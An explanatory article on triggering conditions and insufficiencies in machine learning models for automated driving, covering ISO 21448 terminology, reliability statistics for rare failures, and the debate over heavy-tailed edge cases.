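# Triggering conditions: how particular inputs expose hidden defects in machine learning models

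## What a triggering condition is

A triggering condition is a circumstance that activates an existing weakness in a system and so causes an error. The term comes from the safety engineering of road vehicles. Engineers now also use it for machine learning models, which learn their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A trained model can give correct answers on millions of inputs and wrong ones on a particular kind, even though no part has broken and the code runs as intended. Safety engineers call the lasting weakness behind such errors an insufficiency. It has no visible effect until an input triggers it.

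How often the trigger occurs determines how much harm the weakness does and how hard it is to find. If the trigger occurs every day, people soon get hurt, but a test of ordinary length will probably reveal the problem first. If it occurs once in ten million kilometres of driving, a long test programme may never encounter it, yet a large fleet will still encounter it several times a year.

### From cause to hazard

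A pedestrian detector is a neural network meant to mark every person in images from a car's camera. Suppose its developers trained it on images in which almost every pedestrian is in full view. The shortage of partly hidden pedestrians in the training images is the cause. The resulting insufficiency is that the network detects fully visible people well but partly hidden ones badly. This weakness makes no difference on an empty road or at a crossing where people walk in plain sight. But when a woman steps out from behind a parked van with only her head and shoulders showing, the network marks no pedestrian in the image. Her being partly hidden is the trigger, and the missed detection is an error, meaning a wrong output of the model.

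An error may not cause any harm. A radar may detect an object in the same place, or the network may find the woman a few images later, while the car still has room to stop. If nothing corrects the error in time, the car does not brake and the system breaks a safety requirement, which engineers call a failure. The hazard is the resulting potential for harm, in this case a collision with the woman.

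Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, analysed a pedestrian detector along these lines. He required the system to correctly detect each pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, where the engineers choose N to suit the application. A single missed image is therefore an error but not a failure. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give the physical reason. A car can make up for a momentary lack of braking by braking harder afterwards, but it may not be able to make up for a miss that lasts through the whole approach. They conclude that safety analysis must consider patterns of errors over time. In the example, it also matters how long the woman stays half hidden.

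Remedies can also act at different points in the chain. A more balanced training set addresses the cause, while a comparison with other sensors can catch an error before it causes a failure. Burton warns that there may be no effective way to check for missed objects during operation, in which case only the design of the model can address them.

### Where the terms come from

The concepts of error and failure are older than machine learning. Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr published a model of dependable computing in 2004 in which a fault leads to an erroneous state, which leads to a failure. According to Burton's summary, engineers can reduce risk by removing the causes of faults or by keeping faults from leading to dangerous states.

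The car industry's ISO 26262 series of standards covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. It is based on the assumption that a function would be safe if everything worked as specified, which is doubtful for a car that has to interpret camera images. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) therefore wrote a companion standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise without a fault. The introduction to this standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), includes among its examples a function that cannot correctly perceive its surroundings and an algorithm that copes badly with variation in its sensor data. It specifically mentions machine learning as a field where such problems matter.

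ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a later reaction of the system. The reaction must contribute to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle, or to its inability to catch foreseeable misuse. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. In the standard's example, a car is on a highway when its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance leads to the mistake, and the insufficiency is in the braking system, for instance its low perception accuracy. In the standard's terms, the detector's missed pedestrian is an "output insufficiency" and the car's failure to brake is "hazardous behaviour".

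Human conduct can also be a triggering condition, such as when a driver switches on a highway function in a town and the car fails to react to a stop sign. ISO does not count a driver falling asleep while supposedly supervising the car, because sleeping doesn't contribute to the car's mistake and only removes the person who might have corrected it.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), a preliminary specification, described a "triggering event" as "possibly leading to a hazardous event". In 2022 ISO dropped "possibly" and introduced a separate term, potential triggering condition, for a circumstance whose effect nobody has yet established. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, cites the 2022 standard but still prints the 2019 definition. The difference has some practical importance because a mere suspicion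 could count as a trigger under the older wording.

The 2019 edition also contains the four areas for which the standard is best known. ISO sorts driving scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether the system handles them safely:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Engineers shrink Area 2 by improving the function or restricting its use. They shrink Area 3 by searching for dangerous scenarios, within an acceptable level of effort, and each one they find moves to Area 2. The scenario with the half-hidden woman belongs in Area 3 until somebody notices that the detector misses people like her. Area 4 is included only for completeness. The 2022 edition has the same four areas but uses "hazardous" instead of "unsafe".

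All of this concerns vehicles and their parts. Burton placed the insufficiency inside a trained model and the trigger among the model's inputs, and added the causes of the insufficiency, such as limits in the training data or the architecture. Burton also proposed that the machine learning standards then in preparation, including ISO/PAS 8800, should refer to a causal model of this kind. ISO published that specification in December 2024 as *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to AI systems and proposes a causal model for the sources of their insufficiencies. ISO has since started work on a full 8800 series, with *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* as the part on definitions and concepts, so the vocabulary may change again.

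### Conditions in a scene and inputs to a model

In ISO 21448, a trigger is a condition in a driving scenario, such as a pedestrian half hidden by a van at dusk, whereas Burton uses the term for an input to the model, here an array of pixel values. One scene can produce many different arrays, because moving the camera a few centimetres or fitting a windscreen with different optical properties changes the image. The network may detect the pedestrian in one image and miss her in another.

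The 2019 edition had a separate term for the narrower idea, "erroneous pattern", which it defined as an "input that can trigger unintended behaviour". The 2022 edition does not define this term.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima offer a way to connect the two usages. A condition in the scene can be a trigger only if it affects what the system receives. An obstacle's colour reaches the camera, so it might cause a miss, though it may be irrelevant in any given case. Road friction cannot cause a miss because it does not reach the camera, but it can affect whether the car stops in time afterwards, and so whether anyone gets hurt. They add that a trigger normally combines the object the detector missed with whatever made it hard to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

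The gap between the levels is practical as well as verbal. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) point out in *What's Really Different with AI?* that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the safety analysis of the whole vehicle is finished before work on the AI component begins, and that it requires a traceable link between the two but gives no specific method for making one. An engineer who stages a scene on a test track tries only a few of the inputs that scene could produce. If an engineer instead finds a single image that the model gets wrong, they still have to work out what in the image caused the error and whether it would occur again in real traffic.

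### Why the trigger is not the defect

No circumstance is a triggering condition by itself. A pedestrian walking out from behind a parked van, for example, is a triggering condition only if this activates a defect in the model. The definitions in ISO 21448 reflect this by referring to each other: an insufficiency is a limitation that contributes to hazardous behaviour when a triggering condition activates it, and a triggering condition is a circumstance that activates an insufficiency.

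The two remedies for Area 2 show why it is useful to distinguish a weakness from its trigger. Improving the function removes the weakness, while restricting the function's use, for instance to motorways without parked vans or pedestrians, avoids the trigger but leaves the weakness in place. If the manufacturer later extends the service to city streets, the problem will return even though the model hasn't changed.

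One insufficiency can have many triggers. A detector that misses a woman behind a van may also miss a man behind an umbrella, a child behind a pillar, or the second person in a tight group. An insufficiency's failure region is the set of all inputs on which it produces errors, and each trigger that testers find covers only part of that region. Developers who add pictures of vans to the training data may fix the errors involving vans but still have a detector that misses people behind umbrellas.

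A single condition can also trigger two weaknesses at once, which is a concern for anyone who relies on backups. ISO describes a highway assistant with one weakness in its perception of the road and another in the camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Harm requires an inattentive driver, a circumstance that makes the car steer wrongly, and another that keeps the driver camera from noticing the inattention. The standard treats the two circumstances as separate, but a low sun could blind both cameras at once, which would make the driver camera much less valuable as a backup.

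A trigger for one model may be harmless to another. The 2019 edition gives two examples. In the first, a road surface is painted with an optical illusion of a running child to make drivers slow down, and a vision system may mistake the painting for a real child. ISO suggests radar as a countermeasure, which works because radar does not detect a flat painting as an obstacle. In the second example, an algorithm detects a person on a skateboard, classifies the person as a pedestrian, and then discards the detection because no pedestrian moves that fast. A system without that speed check would treat the skateboarder as a person in the road. A list of triggers therefore describes a particular version of a particular system, since retraining the network can remove some triggers and may well add others.

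### Common triggers and harmless rarities

Only some triggers are rare, and how often a trigger occurs is a separate question from how dangerous it is. Distinguishing the two requires three more terms.

The input domain is the set of all inputs, however rare, that a model may receive under its stated conditions of use. For an automated vehicle, those conditions are its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other circumstances in which it is approved to drive. The operating distribution, which software engineers call the operational profile, is how probable each input is in actual use. The training distribution is how probable each kind of input was in the data the model learned from.

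In the running example, the trouble arises because half-hidden pedestrians were scarce in the training distribution but are common in the operating distribution of any city with cars parked along the kerb. On a motorway, the same detector would have the same weakness and failure region, but it might run for years without encountering this trigger.

A rare input may not expose a defect, because rarity depends only on the distribution of inputs, while being a trigger also depends on the model. For example, someone crossing the road in a full ostrich costume is rare in any data set, but if the network labels the figure as a person, the costume is not a trigger, however rare it is.

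In the four areas, "unknown" describes the engineers' knowledge, not how rare a scenario is, so a common scenario can be in Area 3 if nobody has thought to check it. Nolte and colleagues argue for distinguishing between two sources of this ignorance. One is a situation that no developer foresaw, which would cause just as much difficulty for a system of hand-written rules. The other is a situation that developers knew about but underrepresented in the data set, which is a problem specific to models that learn. Having too little data on half-hidden pedestrians is clearly a problem of the second kind.

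The operating distribution is the hardest of these to specify. Burton defines acceptable safety as a minimum probability, weighted by that distribution, that the model keeps its guarantees, but concedes that nobody can characterise the distribution perfectly for a system as complex as automated driving.

### Faults, attacks and strange inputs

Four other notions overlap with triggers, and people often use them as if they were the same.

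In a hardware fault, something has broken. If a loose cable makes the camera send a black image, the detector will miss every pedestrian, but replacing the cable fixes the problem. With an insufficiency, there is nothing to repair. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, analyse a hypothetical case in which every component works. A car is on an ordinary road that resembles a motorway and runs close to one. The perception software mistakes the road for the motorway and offers hands-off driving. The driver accepts, and the car computes a wrong path and leaves its lane. Under ISO 26262, their analysis put this unintended activation in the lowest class, which carries no safety integrity requirement, because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same situation required further assessment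 of the remaining risk. The case shows how an analysis built around faults can miss a trigger. The distinction between faults and insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO concedes that an insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but justifies having a separate standard because insufficiencies require different measures.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model fail, such as a jacket printed with a pattern designed to hide its wearer from the detector. Like a trigger, it exposes a weakness in the model. But an attacker chooses when to use it, so its frequency in ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the risk, and ISO leaves attacks to a separate cybersecurity standard. The two topics overlap more in research than in the standards. Burton treats both natural disturbances, such as sensor noise, and deliberate manipulation as matters of robustness, because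 both test how a model responds to small changes in its input. The painted child falls somewhere in between, because its makers meant to deceive human drivers rather than a model.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike anything in the training distribution. For a detector trained only on images from dry summer days, the first snowfall is out of distribution. The snow is a trigger only if the detector then makes mistakes, and it may not. A trigger can also be in distribution. The training set contained a few people like the half-hidden woman, and the network misses her anyway. Among the measures for use during operation, Burton lists out-of-distribution detection, a popular safeguard that suppresses or flags the model's output when an input looks unfamiliar. This check is of little help when the input resembles the training data but the model handles it badly.

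An edge case is a situation at the margin of what a system has to handle, such as a man on stilts crossing an unlit road. Engineers usually identify edge cases by judgement, often before anyone has run the model on them, and much of test planning consists of imagining them. Until someone has shown that the stilts cause the model to miss the man, ISO calls them a potential triggering condition. Many edge cases are never confirmed as triggering conditions because the model handles them.

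## The probability theory of rare triggers

The harm a trigger does depends on how often the triggering circumstance arises in use and how often the model goes wrong when it does. The product of these two frequencies is the rate of errors from that trigger. Testers seldom know either frequency, and most of the theory concerns what they can still infer about the product.

### Failure regions and the operating distribution

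Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, wrote the general formula for ordinary software. It makes no assumption about how a program came by its defects, so it applies equally to a trained model. Let P(x) be the probability of input x under the operating distribution, and let D be the failure region of one defect. The rate at which this defect shows itself is

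r = Σ P(x), summed over every input x in D.

The probability that the next input exposes a defect is the sum of the probabilities that it falls in each failure region. Inputs that fall in more than one region count only once.

The size of a failure region is therefore a poor measure of its importance. A detector might fail on every possible image of a man on stilts, but such images rarely occur in use. A much narrower region, such as people half hidden by one popular model of delivery van, could account for most of its errors.

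Software reliability researchers use "fault" or "bug" for what safety engineers call an insufficiency, and they usually count any wrong output as a failure. If a radar or a later image corrects some of a detector's errors, the sum is only an upper limit on failures in the stricter sense.

Burton builds a criterion for acceptable safety from the same ingredients. Write A(x) if an input meets the assumptions under which the model may operate, and G(x) if the system's output keeps its safety guarantee. The system is acceptably safe when

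[Σ P(x) over inputs with both A(x) and G(x)] ÷ [Σ P(x) over inputs with A(x)] ≥ AC,

where AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable probability of keeping the guarantee. One minus the left-hand side is the failure-region sum again, confined to inputs that meet the assumptions.

Since nobody knows P exactly, Burton substitutes a measured failure rate, which is the number of collected inputs on which the system broke its guarantee divided by the total number collected. One minus this rate must exceed AC. The rate ignores the operating distribution and weights every collected input equally. This is correct if all inputs are equally likely in use, or if the collected inputs follow the operating distribution. Burton states this assumption and advises engineers to choose test inputs that reflect the expected distribution.

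Ignoring this advice can make the measured failure rate too high or too low. Suppose developers worried about half-hidden pedestrians fill half a test set with them, and the detector misses a fifth of these and nobody else. The measured failure rate is 10%, even if such pedestrians are so rare in use that the true rate is 0.002%. With no half-hidden pedestrians in the test set, the measured rate would be zero. Burton wants test inputs that are both representative and capable of exposing failures, but these aims conflict when a trigger is rare, because a representative set of ordinary size contains hardly any examples of it. Testers can oversample the trigger and then weight each result by how common the input is in use, as in importance sampling, but this requires at least an estimate of the distribution they lacked.

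### A worked example

Let C be the condition that a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, and suppose C holds for one input in 10,000. The detector fails on 20% of the inputs where C holds and on no others. Its failure rate is 0.2 × 0.0001 = 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 inputs.

Testers draw 10,000 inputs at random from the operating distribution. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − 0.00002)^10,000, which is about e^(−0.2), or 82%. In 37% of such tests, C never comes up. In another 45%, C comes up at least once and the detector happens to handle it correctly every time. This is arguably worse, because the testers then have some reason to regard C as covered. They would need about 150,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

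The operator then moves the same detector to a district where parked cars line every street and C holds for one input in 100. The failure rate rises a hundredfold, to 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002, or one in 500, although the model is unchanged. The testers drew their inputs from the old district. A random test of 10,000 inputs from the new one would show about 20 failures and almost certainly reveal the problem.

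The 20% failure rate depends mainly on the detector, so testers who stage 50 inputs with C should expect about ten failures wherever the car will eventually drive. They can then combine the result with an estimate of how common C is, which varies by district. This works only to the extent that C looks alike at the test site and in the district, since parked lorries may hide people differently from parked cars.

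### How widely the rates vary

In the early 1980s, Boeing engineers under contract to NASA measured the rates at which individual bugs appeared. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, used a method called repetitive-run sampling. They ran a program on random inputs, corrected each bug when it appeared, then restored the original program and began again. Repeating the process let them measure many times how long each bug took to appear, whereas ordinary debugging reveals a bug only once before removing it.

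Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the experiment to six more programs, with 50 runs for each. In a missile-tracking simulation, the most frequent bug caused errors in 46% of executions and the rarest in about six in a million, a ratio of nearly 80,000 to one. The lower figure is rough because the bug appeared in only one of the 50 runs, and the program may have contained others too rare to appear. In every program they tried, Nagel and colleagues found that some bugs were more likely to cause errors than others, contrary to the assumption of many reliability models of the time. A later NASA study of radar-tracking programs, *An experiment in software reliability*, also found that individual faults caused errors at significantly different rates.

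The 1984 study also measured how often the same bugs appeared under a different operating distribution. Two of the programs made earth-satellite calculations from points on the globe. In the first study the points were spread uniformly over the sphere, and in the second they were concentrated near the equator. One bug's rate fell from 8.1% of executions to 1.3%, while another's rose from 0.02% to 0.11%. A third had appeared in about 1% of executions under the old distribution but did not appear in about 6,400 executions under the new one. The overall failure rate at each stage of debugging changed less because many of the individual changes averaged out, so the overall rate can stay stable even when there are large changes in how often individual bugs are triggered.

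### What a test without failures can prove

Suppose that n random inputs have produced no failure. If each input fails with probability p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. This is the starting point of Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper on flight control and similar systems. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

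(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

A clean test of 10,000 inputs therefore supports a claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The claim is true in the worked example, where the real rate is fifteen times lower than this bound, but false after the move to the new district, where the real rate is almost seven times higher than the bound. The rule assumes that the model is fixed, that someone notices every failure, and that the test inputs are drawn independently from the distribution in which the model will work. Successive video images are far from independent, since at 30 images a second, 10,000 of them cover less than six minutes of a single drive.

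Systems on which lives depend require very large amounts of testing. Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most one in a billion, which means a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. A single copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies the average wait is still 114 years, and one failure is weak evidence about the failure rate. They find an exception for systems that seldom have to act. If a system receives one input a day in service and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a single copy falls to 1.3 years. Testing at that speed would not shorten the wait for a flight computer that processes ten inputs a second, or for a car's camera.

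Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit from a different starting point. They ask how probable it is that a program which has run for t₀ hours without failure will run for another t hours. Assume that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that an observer with no prior knowledge treats all values of λ as equally plausible. After t₀ clean hours the plausibility of each value is proportional to e^(−λt₀). Averaging the survival probability e^(−λt) over these values gives

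t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability of no failure is one half, so a period without failure gives even odds of another equally long one. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require first observing a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years.

An observer with good reasons for confidence can start with a stronger belief in the system's reliability, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. A development method's good record is not enough to justify that belief. If the method has succeeded in all n projects so far, their formula puts the chance of success in the next one at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), which is only 11 in 12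 after ten projects.

Littlewood and Strigini note that the aviation requirement of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Redundancy gives less protection against rare failures when programs tend to fail on the same inputs. A vote among three programs that each fail on one input in a million would go wrong on about three inputs in a trillion if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli reject the assumption of independence, citing an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even to versions that different teams developed separately, because some inputs are harder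 than others, so a failure of one version is a sign that the input is difficult for the rest.

If the car in the worked example has a second detector with the same weakness, each fails on 20% of the inputs with C and on no others. Even if their errors are independent once C has occurred, they fail together on 0.0001 × 0.2 × 0.2 of all inputs, or four in a million. Multiplying their overall failure rates gives 0.00002 × 0.00002, or four in ten billion, which is too low by a factor of 10,000 because it counts the one-in-10,000 chance of C twice.

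### What remains after debugging

Testing usually reveals failures, which developers then repair, with diminishing returns. In data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from the testing of a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. Later ones are harder to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

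Bishop and Bloomfield turned this observation into a bound. Consider a defect of rate r, which developers will remove the first time it causes a failure. The chance that it is still present after T hours of use is e^(−rT). If present it contributes r to the failure rate, so its expected contribution is

r × e^(−rT).

The expression r × e^(−rT) is small when r is large, because the defect is almost certainly gone, and also when r is small, because the defect rarely matters. Its derivative with respect to r is (1 − rT) × e^(−rT), which is zero at r = 1/T. The worst defect is therefore one that would appear about once in the elapsed time T, and its expected contribution is 1/(eT), or about 0.37/T. For N defects, the bound is N/(eT).

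After 10,000 hours, for example, a defect that causes a failure once every 100 hours is practically certain to be gone. A defect with a rate of once in a million hours is almost certainly still there, but it adds only a millionth to the hourly failure rate. The worst case is a defect with a rate of once in 10,000 hours, which has a 37% chance of surviving and an expected contribution of 0.000037 failures per hour. Ten such defects would leave an expected rate of 0.00037, or one failure in about 2,700 hours. This result is an average over the possible outcomes of the 10,000 hours, so it does not limit the rate of a defect known to have survived.

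The bound is useful because it requires only an estimate of N and no failure data. It is usually pessimistic, because real defects do not all have the worst possible rate. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread over five orders of magnitude, the bound is too high by a factor of at most about four. They also compared the bound with several data sets. In an experiment with 31 known faults and a stable distribution of inputs, most times to failure were longer than the minimum it predicted, and the worst exception came from a faulty correction. For a family of telephone switches, the mean time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the predicted minimum, but it dropped when customers installed switches at new sites with different patterns of use.

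Three of the assumptions are doubtful for trained models. The bound requires every repair to succeed and to leave the remaining defects unchanged. Bishop and Bloomfield show that a botched repair does little long-term damage to the bound, since the new defect is subject to the same limit, counted from the date of the repair. Littlewood and Strigini are more worried about safety-critical software, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount in the meantime. Retraining a network is more drastic than editing a line of code, as it can alter the model's behaviour on any input. If each retraining produced N new defects with unrelated rates, T would restart at zero every time. At any time T after a retraining, the bound would then allow up to N/e failures over the next period of length T, or about 37 for 100 defects, and this number would never shrink from one version to the next.

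The bound also depends on someone noticing each failure. Bishop and Bloomfield consider defects that must cause d failures before developers correct them, and the bound rises to Nd/(eT). The same formula holds if each failure has a one-in-d chance of leading to a repair. When a detector misses a pedestrian who was never in the car's path, usually nobody notices. If people notice only one miss in 100, the bound is 100 times weaker, and for errors they never notice, it is useless.

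Finally, the operating distribution must not change. Regular variation, such as alternation between winter and summer, does little harm once the system has spent enough time in every mode. A permanent move to a new district is more serious, because the hours in the old district removed only the defects that were frequent there. If a trigger becomes 100 times more common, a defect with an old rate of r now contributes 100 × r × e^(−rT), which is at most 100/(eT).

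Phil Koopman, a longtime researcher on the safety of self-driving cars, objects to calculations based on accumulated driving because any software update or change in the environment may invalidate earlier experience. He made the objection in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a message to a mailing list of safety engineers. A reply under the same title concedes that the assumption of constancy is normally wrong but defends the calculations as a best case, since evidence too weak to support a claim when nothing changes is certainly too weak on a real road.

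### Kinds of input that nobody has seen

The N in Bishop and Bloomfield's formula is hard to estimate for a neural network because there is no obvious way to count a network's weaknesses, whereas developers can guess the number of bugs in a conventional program from its length. Another approach is to count kinds of input and estimate how much of the operating distribution belongs to kinds that have not yet appeared.

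The Good–Turing estimate of the unseen mass uses very little information. I. J. Good published it in 1953 in a paper on the frequencies of species. For a random sample of n items sorted into kinds, the estimate is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of kinds that occur exactly once.

To see why, we can set one item of the sample aside at random. Its kind is missing from the rest only if it was the sole example, which is true of f₁ of the n items. Since this item is a random draw from the same source, f₁/n estimates the chance that a new draw will be of a kind missing from a sample of n − 1 items. For a large sample, the chance is practically the same with n items. If a log of 10,000 street scenes contains 150 kinds that occur once, about 1.5% of future scenes should be of a kind not in the log.

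The 1.5% is an estimate of how often a scene will be of a kind not in the log, not of how often the model will fail. If the model fails on a fifth of those scenes, they add 0.3 percentage points to its failure rate, and if it handles all of them, they add nothing. The model may also still fail on kinds that are in the log.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the method to software testing, where security researchers use programs called fuzzers to generate huge numbers of test inputs automatically. Böhme treats each input as an animal caught in a survey and, for instance, the path it takes through the program as its species. If a fuzzer has found no vulnerability, and any vulnerability would count as a new species, then the chance that the next input exposes one is at most the chance of a new species, which the Good–Turing formula estimates. Böhme tested this on six open-source programs, running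 a fuzzer called AFL for a combined 8.2 months. AFL chooses inputs based on what earlier ones discovered, which violates the assumption of random sampling, but the estimates still had reasonably low bias and improved as the runs grew longer. However, they apply to the inputs that the fuzzer generates, and users or attackers may supply very different ones.

Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, apply similar reasoning to machine learning. They define blind-spot mass as the total probability of all states that occur fewer than τ times in a sample, which equals the unseen mass when τ = 1. With τ = 5, they report a blind-spot mass of about 95% in two unrelated datasets, one of movements recorded by a wrist sensor and one of 275 hospital admissions. They conclude that such systems have too little data on most of what they encounter in use.

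The figure depends on how finely the data are divided. Pal and colleagues tried three divisions of a third dataset, which had 1,533 five-second windows of movement. Sorting by activity alone gave 14 states, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement energy gave 78. Blind-spot mass rose as the states became finer. But even if all 78 states had only four windows each, they would hold 312 windows, or 20% of the data, and for 14 states the limit is below 4%. None of these divisions could produce 95% at τ = 5. The wrist-sensor result came from a much finer division of 1,674 windows, and the hospital result came from sorting 275 admissions by the first four digits of a diagnosis code. Samples this small, spread over so many possible states, will leave most states nearly empty in any field, so the agreement between the two datasets is weak evidence of a general law.

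Pal and colleagues present their method under the Good–Turing name, but they also did not use the formula for their results. They took the observed frequencies as probabilities, so a diagnosis with three admissions out of 275 has probability 3/275. This rule gives every unseen diagnosis probability zero, so the unseen mass is always zero. The 95% is the share of the sample in sparse states. About 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis that at most three others shared.

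A model may also handle sparse states well. The paper derives a ceiling on overall accuracy by splitting it into accuracy on well-supported states and accuracy on sparse ones. The equation holds for any split of the inputs, but it limits overall accuracy only if the model does poorly on the sparse states, and showing that it does requires a separate measurement.

### The heavy-tail argument

Developers of automated vehicles have often relied on a cycle of driving, observing failures and fixing them. In a 2018 blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, Koopman argued that this cycle might never make the vehicles acceptably safe. The real world may contain so many rare surprises that their combined risk stays high, even though each one is unlikely to appear in training or testing. Fixing one would then remove only a tiny part of the combined risk.

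Two hypothetical cars illustrate how this could happen. Both start with a failure rate of one per 10,000 hours, and their developers fix every trigger perfectly after the first failure it causes.

| | Few common triggers | Many rare triggers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triggers | 10 | 100,000 |
| Rate of each trigger | once in 100,000 hours | once in a billion hours |
| Failure rate at the start | once in 10,000 hours | once in 10,000 hours |
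| Triggers repaired in a million hours | 10 | about 100 |
| Failure rate afterwards | once in 220 million hours | once in 10,010 hours |

The second team has repaired ten times as many triggers but has barely reduced the failure rate. In the extreme case, described by Bishop and Bloomfield, if a program contained infinitely many infinitely small faults, testing and correction would leave its failure rate unchanged.

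In the 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman adds that ordinary objects can also produce surprises. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign and a road worker holding a portable one both combine a person, a pole and a sign. The car should stop and then proceed at the fixed sign, but it has to wait until the worker turns the portable one. Such combinations are practically endless, and Koopman thinks companies have come to realise that they cannot collect them all.

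The argument is weaker than it looks if it infers the number of triggers directly from the number of unusual situations. Koopman defines edge cases as things that are missing or under-represented in the training data, and holds that any mistake by a vehicle with working equipment shows that it has encountered one. The world certainly contains a vast number of edge cases under this definition, but a given model may not fail on many of them. The ceiling exists only if the failures themselves have a heavy tail.

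Evidence from conventional software suggests a lighter tail. In the Boeing experiments, the logarithm of the failure rate fell nearly in a straight line as the programmers removed bugs, so each removal cut the rate by a roughly constant factor. Butler and Finelli fitted such a line to one of the programs and found a factor of about four. At that rate, each new bug takes about four times as long to find as the one before. To meet the aviation requirement, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and the last would take some 340,000 years of testing to appear. Even with a light tail, an extreme target can therefore be out of reach. These were small programs, each written by a single programmer, and the weaknesses of a driving network may not follow the same pattern.

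Developers could find out more by counting repeats. If they leave the model unchanged for a million hours, both of the imaginary cars will fail about 100 times. The first car's ten triggers will each cause about ten failures, while nearly all of the second car's failures will have different triggers. The Good–Turing formula uses a list of failures to estimate the chance that the next one will have a new cause, which is close to zero for the first car and close to one for the second. The failures must all come from the same unchanged version of the model, because repairing each defect as soon as it appears prevents repeats and makes any distribution of triggers look heavy-tailed. Developers also have to judge when two failures have the same cause. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) still list the estimation of remaining risk and the effectiveness of debugging among the open questions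 in scenario-based testing of automated vehicles.

A heavy tail of triggers would also be less of an obstacle if one repair could remove many of them at once. If each of the second team's 100 repairs removed a different group of 1,000 triggers, the whole list would be gone. Developers who train on varied data hope for this effect. Images of people behind vans, for example, might also teach a network to find people behind umbrellas and pillars. Koopman doubts this because retraining sometimes fails to fix even the case it was meant for. Koopman suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles the whole task from sensor data to driving.

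The set of possible triggers would also have to stay fairly stable. Suppose new triggers keep appearing, such as new vehicle shapes or new kinds of street sign, and developers perfectly repair the defect each one exposes after its first failure. Each new trigger still causes one failure, so in the long run the number of failures per year equals the number of new triggers per year, however rare each trigger is. A larger fleet drives more kilometres, which lowers the failure rate per kilometre but not the yearly total.

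Whether ordinary repairs are enough also depends on the target. Koopman asks developers to catch only enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, and thinks this could easily take another decade, if it is possible at all. A modest target may be below the ceiling, in which case ordinary repairs can reach it.

The remaining way to defeat the argument is to respond safely to surprises without identifying them in advance. A car that slows down or calls a remote assistant whenever its confidence is low can avoid harm from thousands of triggers that no engineer has listed. Robotaxi companies already use remote assistants in this way. But the car has to detect when it needs help, and Koopman warns that machine learning systems tend to be overconfident in these situations. A detector that has missed the woman behind the van may report an empty road with high confidence, and nothing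 will prompt the car to slow down or call for help.

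## Expert analysis before testing

Engineers can start listing potential triggering conditions before a car's first test drive. They know how cameras and radars work, what the software has to infer from their data and what roads look like, so they can ask which circumstances would make each part fail.

### A lane-centring function, step by step

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US Department of Transportation, analysed lane centring and lane changing in a generic "highway chauffeur". This is a Level 3 system, which does all the driving on certain roads but needs a driver who can take over when prompted. The analysis involved no simulation or road tests.

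Becker and colleagues first limited the operational design domain to divided highways with clear lane markings and no ramps or junctions, at speeds up to about 80 miles an hour. They then broke the function into parts. A camera and radars sense the surroundings, satellite positioning and maps supply the location, and nine algorithms turn this information into a path. One of these algorithms, the lane model, locates the edges of the lane.

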